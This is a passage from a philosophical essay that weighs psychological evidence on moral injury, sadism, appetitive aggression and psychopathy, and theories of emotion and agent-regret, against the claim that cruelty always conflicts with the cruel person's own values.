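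Litz, Walker and colleagues, in *The prevalence of moral distress and moral injury among U.S. veterans* (2025), surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,002 veterans. About 45% had been through an event that went against their moral code, during or outside their service. The researchers classed 5.9% of all the veterans as having moral injury, and another 4.1% as having a milder form they call moral distress.

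Only 14% of the veterans who had been through such an event said that the worst one was something they had done or failed to do themselves. Their odds of moral injury were 3.79 times those of the others. Even so, 124 of these 186 people had neither moral injury nor moral distress. When the answers are weighted to match the whole population of veterans, the share is somewhat more than half.

All of these people reported violating their own values. Someone who tortured a prisoner and thought it right would not have reported a violation, so the survey could not have counted him as morally injured, however distressed he was. Moral injury is therefore evidence about people who did what they think is wrong, and it can't show that everyone who does terrible things believes those things are wrong.

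The percentages also depend heavily on the cutoff score researchers choose. Litz and colleagues counted anyone with an unusually high score, in practice 31 or more out of 56. *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury* (Nilsson, Ohlsson and colleagues, 2025) used the same questionnaire with Swedish veterans but set the cutoff at 37. Only 8 of the 504 veterans who reported a morally challenging event reached it. The two countries are hard to compare, because the Swedish missions were probably less violent than many American ones and only a third of the Swedish veterans contacted for the study replied.

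Moral injury is also common outside the armed forces. Maguen, in *Prevalence of moral injury in nationally representative samples of combat veterans* (2025), found that healthcare workers were about as likely as combat veterans to screen positive, and that both groups were about twice as likely as first responders. *Moral injury in animal care workers* (2026) applied the American threshold for moral injury to people who work with animals, and 17.4% met it. That sample wasn't nationally representative, so its rate can't be directly compared with the rate for veterans, but it suggests that moral events at work can badly distress people who haven't been in mortal danger.

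### How the distress wears off

The historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a case in which distress fell as the killing went on. Reserve Police Battalion 101 was a unit of mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg whom the Nazi regime sent to occupied Poland. In July 1942 their commander was ordered to kill the Jews of the village of Józefów. In tears, he told the older men that anyone who didn't feel up to it could step out. A few did. The others shot people at close range for most of a day, though some asked to be excused or slipped away partway through. That evening the men were shaken and angry, drank heavily and did not want to talk about it.

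Their superiors noticed and changed the procedure. In the next massacre, auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did most of the shooting. The policemen often cleared ghettos and forced people onto trains to the Treblinka death camp, which they found much easier because they did not see the deaths. When they had to shoot again, many had grown used to it. Some became eager killers, while a minority kept finding ways to avoid taking part.

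Browning relied mainly on what the men told West German prosecutors in the 1960s. They had good reason to exaggerate their reluctance and hide any enthusiasm, so the early distress may be overstated. Their accounts of later ease are more believable because admitting it did not help them. Browning also found that few of the men who refused gave a moral reason. Most said they had been too weak. They may have said this to avoid insulting their comrades, but it also fits the laboratory finding that part of harm aversion is a physical reaction to the act.

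Many of these policemen seem to have had less and less feeling to suppress as they continued to harm people. If the argument against cruelty were right, they would have had to keep suppressing their feelings for as long as the harm went on.

The psychologist Albert Bandura proposed that this happens through what he called moral disengagement. He thought that most people refrain from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, but can turn off this self-condemnation in particular situations. They can tell themselves that the act serves a good cause, give it a harmless name, or compare it with something worse. They can hold their superiors responsible, or spread the responsibility over a group so that nobody seems to have much of it. They can also avoid learning what happened to the victims, think of them as less than human, or blame them for their suffering.

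The soldier at the checkpoint used one of these methods long before he fired, when he practised seeing targets instead of people. This habitual kind of suppression needn't feel like a struggle. By the time someone acts, he may sincerely believe that his action is acceptable.

Bandura's work gives the argument some support. Several of the methods he describes involve false beliefs, for example that the victims can hardly feel anything, or that the man who drove the train played no part. Someone who reasoned well would find these beliefs harder to hold. But the methods make harm bearable to people who don't want to be cruel. A person with a cruel value wants the victim to suffer, so believing that the victim can't suffer wouldn't help him.

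Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo's *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (2005) tested Bandura's theory in prisons in the American South. It compared staff who carried out executions, staff who supported the prisoners and the families, and guards who took no part. The executioners were the most likely to justify the death penalty, to deny personal responsibility and to dehumanise the condemned. The support staff rejected such thinking more firmly than the uninvolved guards did. This is what the theory predicts, but the study compared staff at only one point in time, so it doesn't show whether the job had changed the executioners or whether people who already thought this way had agreed to do it.

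Cameron and Payne (2012), in *The Cost of Callousness*, found experimental evidence that suppressing compassion affects how people see themselves. They showed people pictures of others in need and asked one group to suppress their compassion, a second to suppress their distress and a third to let themselves feel any emotion that arose. Afterwards everyone rated how central morality was to their identity and how strictly people should follow moral rules. In the group that had suppressed compassion, people who still considered morality central to their identity tended to be more willing to say that moral rules could be broken, while those who insisted on the rules tended to care less about being moral.

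Cameron and Payne suggest that suppressing compassion conflicts with people's moral self-image, and that people then resolve the conflict. This supports the idea that callousness causes psychological strain. But the people in the experiment resolved the conflict by lowering their moral standards or caring less about them. An argument that inner conflict pushes people away from cruelty would need them to do the opposite.

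### Other reasons for the suffering

People who suffer after harming others may be distressed by something other than the harm they did. In war, the most likely other cause is danger. *Development of a Group Psychotherapy for Combat Veterans With Moral Injury* notes that the same event in combat can be both morally wrong and life-threatening, and no questionnaire fully separates the two. The pretend murders and the shock experiments rule out danger and most fear of punishment. Fear of punishment is harder to rule out when a veteran has killed a civilian or a policeman has taken part in a massacre, because he may be distressed about going to prison rather than about the victim.

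Other people's disapproval may matter even more. *Appetitive Aggression as a Resilience Factor against Trauma Disorders*, a study of German veterans of the Second World War, says that symptoms of PTSD usually appear only after soldiers come home, and suggests that guilt and social rejection play a part. Killing is normal in a unit at war and often earns praise, but at home a soldier's own family may not want to hear about it. If his distress begins there, it could come from shame before others, from his own conscience or from both. The secret choices in the shock experiment are the best evidence that people care even when nobody will find out, but the stakes were a few pounds and a few shocks.

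MDedge summarises a study of 603 Vietnam veterans who had sought help. Those who had been involved in atrocities were more depressed and had more suicidal thoughts, even after the researchers accounted for combat in general. Guilt explained only a small part of this link, while PTSD explained more. If the distress came mainly from a conflict between what these veterans had done and what they valued, guilt would probably explain much of it. But people don't always recognise or admit guilt, so this is only moderate evidence against that explanation.

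Nearly all the evidence on real harm is self-reported. MacNair found no sign that veterans who had killed exaggerated their symptoms in general. They scored the same as other veterans on a scale meant to detect such exaggeration, and they reported no more clumsiness or tremors. But she could not check who had really killed. She suspects that some veterans denied killing because the memory was too painful, and that others falsely claimed it to remember themselves as braver than they had been. False denials would hide some of the distress that comes from killing, and false claims could bias the comparison in either direction.

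Like the soldier at the checkpoint, most of the people in these studies probably did not want anyone to suffer, although some fighters say they enjoyed the violence. MacNair regretted that the Vietnam survey did not distinguish killing in self-defence from killing in a rage, or eager volunteers from reluctant conscripts. The Iraq soldiers answered much the same yes-or-no question about killing, and neither group was asked whether they had wanted the other person to suffer.

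## Do some people enjoy cruelty without inner conflict?

Psychologists who study sadism ask people whether they agree with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting", and some students and other ordinary adults do, at least up to a point. Researchers call this enjoyment of others' suffering everyday sadism, to distinguish it from sexual sadism and the cruelty of serial killers. If the argument's first step is true of everyone, these people must also be suppressing harm aversion and must suffer after they hurt someone.

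### Working for the chance to hurt someone

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, offered 71 psychology students a choice of four unpleasant jobs. The students could kill live pill bugs, hand the bugs to an experimenter who would kill them, clean dirty toilets or put up with the pain of ice water. The bugs sat in cups with the names Muffin, Ike and Tootsie on them, and the killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound. (A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.)

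Just over a quarter of the students chose to kill bugs, and they had the highest sadism scores. A sadism score one standard deviation higher went with roughly double the odds of choosing this job, after the researchers controlled for gender, fear of bugs, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). Without controlling for gender and fear of bugs, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. Among students with high sadism scores, those who had killed bugs reported more pleasure than those who had not. But a bug is a poor stand-in for a person, and someone who thinks bugs feel nothing can enjoy crushing them without wanting anything to suffer.

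In the second experiment, another 71 students had the chance to hurt a human being. Each played a reaction-speed game against an opponent who was supposedly in another room, and the winner of a round could blast the loser with unpleasant noise for up to five seconds. The opponent was fictitious and always chose a noise level of zero, so the students had nothing to avenge. Some students could deliver the blast at once, while the other 39 had to either count how often a letter appeared in a few paragraphs of nonsense text first or skip the blast.

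When the blasts took no effort, psychopathy predicted aggression about as well as sadism did (the correlations were 0.62 for psychopathy and 0.57 for sadism). When they took effort, the correlation was 0.40 for sadism and 0.22 for psychopathy. That is roughly what one would expect if sadists want others to be in pain and psychopaths merely don't mind it, since a callous person has no reason to count letters for a blast that gains them nothing. But once the researchers controlled for the other traits, the result for sadism fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08), so the evidence is thin for the paper's most striking claim, that only sadists will work to hurt an innocent person.

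Later results are mixed. *Examining motivational profiles in the dark personality tetrad* (2025) found that people with higher sadism scores would choose to see unpleasant images for a smaller reward in points. But Lasko (2021), in *Articulating the Heart of Darkness*, ran an online game in which players could steal from an opponent, and none of her four measures of sadism predicted how aggressively people played overall. This may be because losing points doesn't hurt an opponent enough to interest a sadist. In *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, people with high sadism scores were more willing to inflict emotional harm of the kind they read about (a correlation of 0.37), but reported only slightly more pleasure at reading about it (0.13). These questionnaires probably identify people who are slightly more inclined to cruelty than most, and few for whom cruelty is a central motive.

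### The mood afterwards

Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019), in *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*, examined how sadistic people feel while hurting someone and soon afterwards. They ran eight studies with 2,255 participants, who could, for example, play harsh noise into another person's headphones or decide how much hot sauce someone who hated spicy food had to eat. The more sadistic participants were more aggressive, towards innocent people as well as people who had provoked them, and enjoyed the aggression more.

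One of the studies came close to testing whether such people are cruel or merely callous. Chester explains in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that the researchers told half of the participants their noise had given the other person a painful migraine, and the other half that it had only been a little annoying. Sadistic participants enjoyed the aggression more than others did only if they thought the victim had suffered. If they thought the victim hadn't suffered, they enjoyed it less than others did. This is perhaps the best experimental evidence that ordinary people can have cruel values.

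These people get pleasure from the victim's pain only because they already want the victim to suffer, so the pain isn't just a means to pleasure. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, made a similar argument against the view that kind people only want pleasure. Someone who didn't care whether a friend got well would feel no joy at the news. Similarly, someone who didn't care whether a stranger had a migraine would have no reason to be disappointed if the stranger suffered only a mild annoyance.

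The sadistic participants didn't stay cheerful, and soon after the aggression they reported more negative feelings, such as sadness and anger. Chester says in the University of Kentucky's *Do Sadists Feel Sad After Inflicting Pain?* that the researchers had expected the opposite, so they probably weren't looking for a comforting result.

The drop in mood suggests that cruelty can be bad even for those who enjoy it. A defender of the argument could attribute the drop to delayed harm aversion, but sadness and anger are not good evidence of sympathy. Someone who felt sorry for the victim would be more likely to report guilt, and would have no obvious reason to be angry except at themselves. Chester compares the effect to a hangover, and suggests that sadists might look for another victim to get rid of it, as some drinkers treat a hangover with another drink. Like a drinker with a hangover, a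 sadist could feel worse afterwards without thinking they had done anything wrong.

Some of the low mood may even come from missing a chance to be cruel. In the bug experiment, sadistic students who had chosen a job other than killing felt the least pleasure. Buckels and colleagues suggest that these students may have regretted their choice. If so, their regret had nothing to do with the victim, like that of the man who was sorry to have poisoned his neighbour's dogs all in one night.

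Violent video games let us compare real violence with violence that hurts nobody. *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games* reports that more sadistic people were in a better mood than others after playing one. If they feel good after pretend violence and bad after real violence, the presence of a real victim might explain the difference, which would help the defender. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and the more sadistic players also reported more positive feelings than others after a non-violent game. The violent game differed only in that they had fewer negative feelings after it.

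People may not know or admit that they are suppressing distress, but reflexes are harder to control. Most people startle more strongly at a sudden noise while looking at an unpleasant picture. According to *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy*, people with high sadism scores startled less in general, and unpleasant pictures did little to strengthen the reflex. If they were suppressing a normal amount of distress, one would expect some of it to affect the reflex. Years of practice might have dulled the reflex, but then they would no longer have much distress to suppress.

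### Fighters who enjoyed violence

Thomas Elbert, Roland Weierstall and their colleagues at the University of Konstanz have interviewed people who did far worse than subject others to loud noise or hot sauce, including people who committed murder. They study what they call appetitive aggression, violence that the perpetrator finds appealing and exciting.

*Appetitive Aggression as a Resilience Factor against Trauma Disorders* reports on 51 German veterans of the Second World War, with an average age of nearly 87, who were asked how much they had enjoyed violence during the war. Those who had enjoyed it more reported milder PTSD symptoms over the decades since, with a standardised effect of −0.31. Weierstall and colleagues had already reported a similar pattern among Rwandans imprisoned for their part in the 1994 genocide, in *The Thrill of Being Violent as an Antidote to Posttraumatic Stress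 Disorder in Rwandese Genocide Perpetrators* (2011).

Köbach, Schaal and Elbert (2015), in *Combat high or traumatic stress*, interviewed 213 former members of armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo. Fighters who had committed more violence tended to find it more appealing, but did not have more symptoms of trauma. Köbach, Nandi and colleagues (2015), in *Violent Offending Promotes Appetitive Aggression Rather than Posttraumatic Stress*, repeated the study with a larger group of former soldiers in Burundi. The best predictor of a soldier's enjoyment of violence was the number of violent acts he had committed, and the best predictor of his trauma symptoms was the number of traumatic events he had been through. MacNair, in contrast, found that Vietnam veterans who had killed had much worse symptoms than those who had not.

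Whether fighters suffer from committing violence may depend on whether they chose to fight. *Disarming Ex-Combatants' Minds* summarises a study of 204 fighters interviewed in the Congolese city of Goma in 2011. Among forced recruits, those who had committed more violence had worse PTSD. Volunteers showed no such link, even though they had committed more violent acts and enjoyed them more. *Aggression inoculates against PTSD symptom severity* suggests that the two groups store their memories differently. Reminders of violence bring back fear in forced recruits because they become connected with memories of being afraid, while for volunteers they may become connected with something more like the excitement of a hunt.

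Interviews held after the fighting can't establish that enjoyment protects people, which is what the word "inoculates" implies. Severe symptoms may make men remember violence with less pleasure, and men who boast of having enjoyed it may not want to admit to nightmares. Enjoyment doesn't make anyone immune, since *Predictors of posttraumatic stress and appetitive aggression in active soldiers* describes both as widespread among combatants. PTSD is also an imperfect measure of guilt. Still, if harming people always hurt those who did it, so little connection between violence and distress among the volunteers would be surprising.

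It is less clear how many of these fighters had cruel values. The comparison with hunting suggests that some may not have, because a hunter can love the chase and the kill and still prefer the deer to die quickly. Such fighters may have enjoyed the danger, the power or the company more than anyone's pain.

### From revulsion to pleasure

Some of the policemen in Browning's *Ordinary Men* became eager killers, although their first massacre had shaken the battalion. In *The Intrinsic Appeal of Evil* (1999), Roy Baumeister and Keith Campbell used the opponent-process theory of emotion to explain changes like this. In this theory, the body counters any strong reaction with an opposite one that brings it back to normal. A first-time parachutist is terrified during the fall and elated on the ground. With each jump, the terror weakens, while the elation grows stronger and starts sooner.

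Baumeister and Campbell suggest that hurting people can work in the same way. The first time, a person feels disgust, then a mildly pleasant relief. With repetition, the disgust shrinks and the pleasure grows, until he may start to look for chances to hurt people. Baumeister and Campbell think most people never get that far, because guilt keeps them from pursuing the pleasure or even admitting to it.

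Direct evidence is scarce because nobody can ethically train people to be cruel. In *Killing Begets Killing* (2007), the psychologist Andy Martens and colleagues found that people who had begun by killing some bugs went on to kill more, but this doesn't show that they came to enjoy it. Sympathy also made a difference in this research. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* reports that people who saw themselves as more similar to the bugs killed fewer.

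Chester and colleagues found that their sadistic participants felt good during the aggression and bad afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. If sadistic pleasure is a rebound from disgust, it should outlast the act, as the parachutist's elation outlasts the jump. But opponent-process theory also covers experiences that are pleasant from the start, such as drinking or taking drugs, and it predicts that these will leave people feeling low. If hurting others has become pleasant in itself for some people, the theory would predict the drop in mood that Chester and colleagues found. The low mood would then be the body's correction for a strong pleasure, and would not be evidence about the person's values.

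A defender might reply that if the pleasure is a rebound from revulsion, some revulsion must remain. Even if it does, that doesn't show that the person would rather not be cruel. An experienced parachutist is presumably still a little afraid too, but we don't conclude that he would rather have stayed in the plane.

### Violence as a duty

Other people do harm without enjoying it or thinking it wrong. In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that most violence has a moral motive: the people who commit it feel entitled or even obliged to do so. They think people usually commit violence to create, protect or repair what they see as proper relationships. A father may beat his son because he thinks a parent must uphold his authority, and a man may kill a member of a rival family because he thinks he must avenge a death in his own. Fiske and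 Rai do not claim that such acts are right.

If people commit violence because they think it is right, their aversion to harming others can feel like a temptation to neglect their duty. Most of the policemen in Browning's study who refused to shoot called themselves weak, as one would expect if they thought they ought to have shot. An avenger in a feud might feel guilty only if he let his enemy go.

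Moral violence is often a means to something else, such as deterrence. But someone who thinks a traitor deserves to suffer may want the suffering for its own sake, in which case his moral beliefs support a cruel value.

Fiske and Rai's claim that most violence is morally motivated is bold and hard to check, because much of the evidence comes from people explaining their own actions, and they may use morality as an excuse. Bandura would often attribute to moral disengagement what Fiske and Rai attribute to a moral motive. Knowing whether the moral belief came before the wish to harm helps to distinguish the two. A young man who follows a custom of blood revenge older than anyone in his village, for example, is unlikely to have invented it to quiet his conscience. Even if Fiske and Rai are right about only some violence, a defender can't assume that everyone who harms others is acting against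 his own standards.

### The psychopath as a counterexample

Philosophers often use the psychopath as an example of an untroubled wrongdoer. Psychopathy is a group of traits that includes shallow emotions, a lack of empathy, a readiness to manipulate people, and an impulsive, antisocial way of life. Most of these traits involve callousness more than cruelty, so a psychopath is not the most obvious example of someone with cruel values.

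Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 121 male prisoners as they looked at pictures of hands and feet in painful situations, such as a finger caught in a door. The prisoners had to imagine this happening either to themselves or to someone else. The 37 men with the highest psychopathy scores responded in the usual way when they imagined their own pain, but not when they imagined someone else's. Among all the prisoners, those with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy had less activity in the amygdala and the insula, which are involved in feeling fear and pain.

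Among the high scorers, these emotional traits also correlated with more activity in the ventral striatum, an area associated with reward. This might mean some of them liked the thought of another person in pain, but the area responds to many things, so activity there isn't enough to show enjoyment.

Another experiment from 2013, by Harma Meffert and colleagues, suggests that psychopathic people can empathize more than they normally do. According to *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, the researchers showed people clips of a hand being hurt and also caused them similar pain. When people with psychopathy simply watched the clips, their brain activity resembled their response to their own pain less than it did in the comparison group. The difference largely disappeared when the researchers asked them to imagine what the person in the clip was feeling. In *Reply*, Keysers,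 Meffert and Gazzola (2014) therefore distinguish spontaneous from deliberate empathy.

The two experiments are hard to reconcile because Decety's prisoners were also told to imagine another person's pain, and their responses were still unusual. Sex may also matter. *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking* found that psychopathy scores in female prisoners were linked to how brain areas worked together, but not to how strongly those areas responded. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* warns that inferring empathy from brain activity alone is somewhat speculative.

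If Meffert and colleagues are right, a defender could say that even psychopaths have the beginnings of harm aversion. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* similarly points out that most earlier experiments recorded how psychopathic people react without instructions, which can't show that they are unable to react normally. But the argument describes people who suppress their feelings, like the soldier at the checkpoint, who had to make an effort not to feel. Psychopathic people seem to feel little in the first place unless they try to.

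Some critics think philosophers should be much more careful with the diagnosis of psychopathy. Jalava and Griffiths, in *Philosophers on Psychopaths* (2017), argue that several philosophers have systematically misread or simplified the data to support their views about whether psychopaths are responsible for what they do. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen proposes criteria for keeping false positives, people wrongly classified as psychopaths, out of research samples. His paper appeared in *Psychopathy*, a special issue edited by Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan (2018).

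In the same issue, Heidi Maibom's *What Can Philosophers Learn from Psychopathy?* concludes that most grand claims about psychopathy settling old debates in moral philosophy are overblown. She asks what difference it makes if empathy comes in degrees and if we distinguish primary from secondary psychopathy. Secondary psychopaths are usually described as anxious and volatile, so they would be poor examples of cruel people without inner conflict.

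Given these criticisms, a defender should also hesitate to dismiss psychopaths as people whose reason is impaired. A meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) found little evidence that psychopaths have any fundamental problem with moral judgement.

The volunteers in Congo and the students who enjoyed making noise only when it hurt someone are better counterexamples than psychopaths, because they don't depend on a disputed diagnosis. Together with the startle results, they make it very hard to believe that cruelty always hurts the cruel. The argument's conclusion is about every fully rational agent, so a few contented exceptions are enough to undermine the argument, even if cruelty hurts most people who harm others.

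Contentment doesn't prove that someone is rational, though. A smoker can enjoy every cigarette and still wish he had never started. None of these studies asked whether people would keep their taste for cruelty after careful reflection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others’ Pain*, Buckels speaks of sadistic tendencies among "otherwise well-adjusted people". Yet sadism correlated with somewhat lower conscientiousness in her noise experiment (−0.28), and many psychopaths are impulsive enough to ruin their own plans. Low conscientiousness and impulsiveness may well be failures of reason, but they would not show that cruelty is one, because such people would plan just as badly if they lost their cruelty and stayed impulsive.

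## What does distress over harming show about what a person values?

Many people who harm others feel bad about it, though some sadists and fighters don't. The argument's second step is that this distress is a sign that harming conflicts with other things they value. But many feelings have little to do with a person's values. Chopping an onion can make a man cry, and he can dread seeing a dentist he is glad to have. Whether distress over harming is different depends on what an emotion is and what the distress is about.

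Suppose a man tortures prisoners for a militia. One prisoner informed on the torturer's brother, and the other side then shot the brother. The torturer wants this prisoner to suffer for it and would not be satisfied with a painless punishment, so he has a cruel value. He has thought about whether he is doing the right thing and sincerely believes that he is. Yet he feels sick during every session and vomits in the yard afterwards.

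### Judgement, perception or bodily feeling

In *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance*, Nussbaum argues that emotions are judgements. Her main example is her grief for her mother. Grief is about a person, she says, whereas a gust of wind can knock someone over without being about anything. Grief also involves believing that the person was enormously important and is gone for good. Nussbaum takes from the Stoics the idea that judging has two stages. Something first appears to a person to be a certain way, and the person then accepts that appearance, rejects it or leaves the matter open. The sun looks about a foot wide, for example, but an adult who knows some astronomy rejects that appearance. Nussbaum thinks that grief is itself the acceptance that someone so important is gone for good. If she had told the nurses that she had lost someone she deeply loved and was not at all disturbed,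 she would not really have accepted what she was saying.

On this theory, if the torturer's sickness is part of an emotion such as horror or pity, he judges that something terrible is happening to the prisoner. He also judges that the prisoner's pain is good, so he contradicts himself. Metapsychology's review of Nussbaum's *Upheavals of Thought* discusses a woman who grieves for a violent partner although she believes she is better off without him. Nussbaum answers that people can hold contradictory beliefs. *What if Kant Had Had a Cognitive Theory of the Emotions?* describes her view of emotional conflict as moving back and forth between beliefs, not as a fight between parts of the self. The torturer would then alternate between horror and satisfaction.

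Even if Nussbaum is right that emotions are judgements, a torturer's vomiting doesn't show what he judges. She thinks that bodily changes often accompany grief but are no part of what grief is, and that she would still have been grieving if her pulse had never gone above sixty. Presumably the same goes for vomiting, so we would have to know what the torturer thinks. The prisoner's agony may seem terrible to him without his accepting that it is, just as the sun looks small to an astronomer who knows it isn't. Nussbaum notes that Aristotle and Seneca both allowed for reactions of this kind, as when a sudden sight startles someone who is not yet afraid. If the torturer's sickness is only a reaction of this kind, he has made only one judgement and does not contradict himself.

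Other philosophers think that emotions are more like perceptions. A straight pencil in a glass of water looks bent even to people who know it is straight. Grzankowski points out in *Navigating Recalcitrant Emotions* that there is nothing incoherent about this. On the perceptual theory, torture looks bad to the torturer when he feels sick, but he doesn't believe it is bad.

A defender might still appeal to the perceptual theory, since we normally trust our eyes unless we have a reason not to. When a pencil looks bent in water, we dismiss the appearance because we can take the pencil out and check, but the torturer may have no comparable way to check his sickness. His sickness would then be evidence that torture is bad rather than that he values the prisoner's welfare, so it would not show that his values conflict.

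The psychologist William James held that emotions are feelings of changes in the body. On the simplest version of this theory, the torturer's sickness is a side effect of his work, like a bricklayer's backache. It gives him a reason to take a pill, work shorter hours or leave the job to someone else, but it gives him no information about torture. Nussbaum objects that grief is about something, whereas a fluttering stomach is not. More recent followers of James, such as Jesse Prinz and Antonio Damasio, describe emotions as perceptions of bodily changes, so Grzankowski groups them with the perceptual theorists. If those bodily changes carry information about dangers and losses, the torturer's sickness is again something like the bent pencil.

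So only the judgement theory would make the torturer's distress a contradiction, and many philosophers reject that theory because some people, like him, have feelings that don't match what they sincerely believe.

### Feelings that outlast the judgement against them

D'Arms and Jacobson (2003), in *The Significance of Recalcitrant Emotion*, call an emotion recalcitrant if it persists even though the person's judgement is in tension with it. Kurth's example in *Emotion* is the Skywalk, a viewing platform high above a canyon. It could hold 71 fully loaded jumbo jets, yet some visitors are terrified even though they know it is safe.

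If fear is a judgement, these visitors believe that the platform is dangerous and also that it isn't, which seems too harsh. If fear is like seeing a pencil in water as bent, there is nothing wrong with them. Grzankowski thinks this is too lenient. Someone who considers a dog harmless shouldn't be afraid of it, and a consistent person would change either the belief or the fear.

Brady (2009), in *The Irrationality of Recalcitrant Emotions*, tries to explain what is wrong with emotions that persist against our own judgment. Fear captures and holds attention. A man who is afraid of burglars at night listens for further noises and is ready to take them as signs of danger, which is useful if someone may be downstairs. But if he has already concluded that nobody is there, his fear still inclines him to accept a view he has rejected, and it wastes attention and effort on a question he has settled.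 Brady contrasts this with insuring a house that one believes won't burn down, which isn't wasteful because it serves the legitimate goal of financial security. He adds that the frightened man would be plainly irrational if he changed his mind merely because his fear inclined him to, since he would have no new reason. Visual illusions are different because they don't hold our attention against our will or incline us to believe in them.

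On Brady's account, the torturer does have a rational fault, but it is not the one that a defender needs. The trouble comes from an emotion that pulls against a settled judgement. The torturer's settled judgement is that the prisoner deserves to suffer, so he would get rid of the fault by becoming hardened to his work. If he gave up torture only because it made him sick, Brady would have to call that change of mind irrational. (Huckleberry Finn, who can't bring himself to turn in a runaway slave although he thinks he should, would be in the same position.)

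It would be different if feeling sick made the torturer notice something. Suppose he keeps looking at the prisoner's face and realises that the prisoner is about sixteen and can hardly have known what would happen to the man he named. He then has a new reason to stop, and Brady does not object to changing one's mind for a new reason. Brady has also argued that emotions can help us understand what is valuable by holding our attention. Monteleone (2017), in *Attention, Emotion, and Evaluative Understanding*, replies that such attention does more harm than good on its own, and helps only people with the right skills and motives for learning from it. A torturer who can't stop thinking about a prisoner may come to see him more clearly, or he may just go over his reasons for hating him.

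Armitage, extending a proposal by Sabine Döring, thinks a recalcitrant emotion makes people irrational only when it leads them to reason from claims they don't believe, without the kind of justification that usually makes this sensible. A lawyer has such a justification when she plans a defence around her client's innocence without believing in it. So a torturer who vomits and then carries on as planned may not be making this mistake.

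Feeling torn is a poor measure of whether someone's attitudes are inconsistent. Grzankowski argues that two attitudes can be in rational tension without the person feeling or noticing any conflict. If he is right, a torturer who sleeps well might have inconsistent attitudes. A torturer might also vomit while having consistent attitudes, if the sickness is only a physical reaction.

### Regret without a mistake

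The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a different reason not to treat distress as a sign of error. He thought people can be right to feel terrible about something they were right to do or could not have avoided.

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Williams compares moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Someone who thinks a train leaves at six, and also that it leaves at seven, drops one of these beliefs completely on seeing the timetable. But a man who wants both to go to sea and to stay with his sick father may still want whichever he gives up. Williams thinks moral conflicts often resemble conflicts of desire in this respect. A duty outweighed by a stronger one can still leave what philosophers call a moral remainder, something the person is right to regret.

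The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) describes the officer of a wrecked ship who uses an oar to beat drowning people away from an overcrowded lifeboat. He saves as many lives as possible, but the memory torments him. It would be wrong to tell him that he did what morality required and so shouldn't give it a second thought. On Williams's view, the officer also had a duty to the people in the water, and his anguish is a justified response to what he did to them.

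On both Williams's and Beirlaen's accounts, the officer can recognise a duty to protect the people in the boat and a duty to help the people in the water without contradicting himself. The difficulty is that if he has both duties, it seems he ought to do both. But he can't, and many philosophers think that nobody ought to do what is impossible. Williams denied that two separate duties add up to a duty to do both. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, thinks it is too crude to deny this in every case, and would let duties add up only where this respects the principle that "ought" implies "can".

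Fives (2024) objects that Williams has to do more to explain why someone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed. Most outweighed reasons leave people with little or no regret. Someone who gives up a view to book a cheaper hotel room, for example, doesn't feel much regret. The most natural explanation of why the officer's case is different is that he injured people who had a claim on his help. In *Moral Luck* (1981), Williams similarly says of politics that people cheated or injured by a justified policy still have a justified complaint, and that nobody can demand that they accept the justification.

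*Moral Luck* also contains Williams's best-known example, a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, spells out that the driver was sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed. The driver will still feel something that a passenger in the cab would not, which Williams calls agent-regret. A person can feel it only about his own actions or those he took part in. Other people will rightly try to comfort the driver, but they would have some doubts about him if he accepted their comfort too readily. Williams grants that such feelings can be excessive and self-punishing, but he thinks only "an insane concept of rationality" would require a rational person never to have them.

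The driver's distress is good evidence that he cares about the child. It isn't evidence of a conflict among his values, because the child's life didn't stand in the way of anything he wanted. The officer does have competing values, but his distress doesn't show that he ranked them wrongly. The same is true of the soldier at the checkpoint. Williams thinks that anyone who feels regret wishes events had gone differently, and may wish he had never faced the choice. But he can wish this without wishing, on balance, that he had chosen differently. The soldier wishes the man had not run at him, but in the same situation he would still fire.

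This defence works less well for the torturer. The officer saw the deaths as terrible but necessary to save the others, whereas the torturer wants the prisoner's pain for its own sake. If that pain distresses him, he can't say he would gladly have achieved his goal without it, because the pain is his goal. Perhaps he wants it as revenge for his brother and regrets it as the pain of a frightened boy. Even so, he is more deeply divided than the officer, whether or not that makes him irrational. This assumes that the prisoner's pain is what makes him sick.

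### What the distress is about

On the flight home to her dying mother, Nussbaum was angry with the flight attendants for smiling as if everything were normal. Her anger soon faded when she realised they had not meant to upset her. Emotions often change when a person gives up the belief behind them, so we can learn what the torturer's distress is about by asking what would make it stop.

A torturer's distress may be a reaction to blood and screams rather than to the prisoner's pain. Suppose a doctor had secretly given the prisoner an anaesthetic and told him to scream, and the torturer found out. If the torturer still felt sick, the prisoner's pain would not be the cause. This is quite possible, since the people in Cushman and colleagues' experiment showed signs of stress before violent acts that they knew were fake, and a trainee surgeon can feel sick while helping a patient. Now suppose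 instead that the torturer used a silent, bloodless method that hurt just as much. If he then felt fine, he probably never minded the pain.

He may instead be upset about the kind of man the work makes him. Perhaps he has always thought of himself as a soldier and is ashamed to be doing a butcher's job. That shame might fade if his comrades persuaded him that only the strongest men can do the work, even though the prisoner would suffer just as much.

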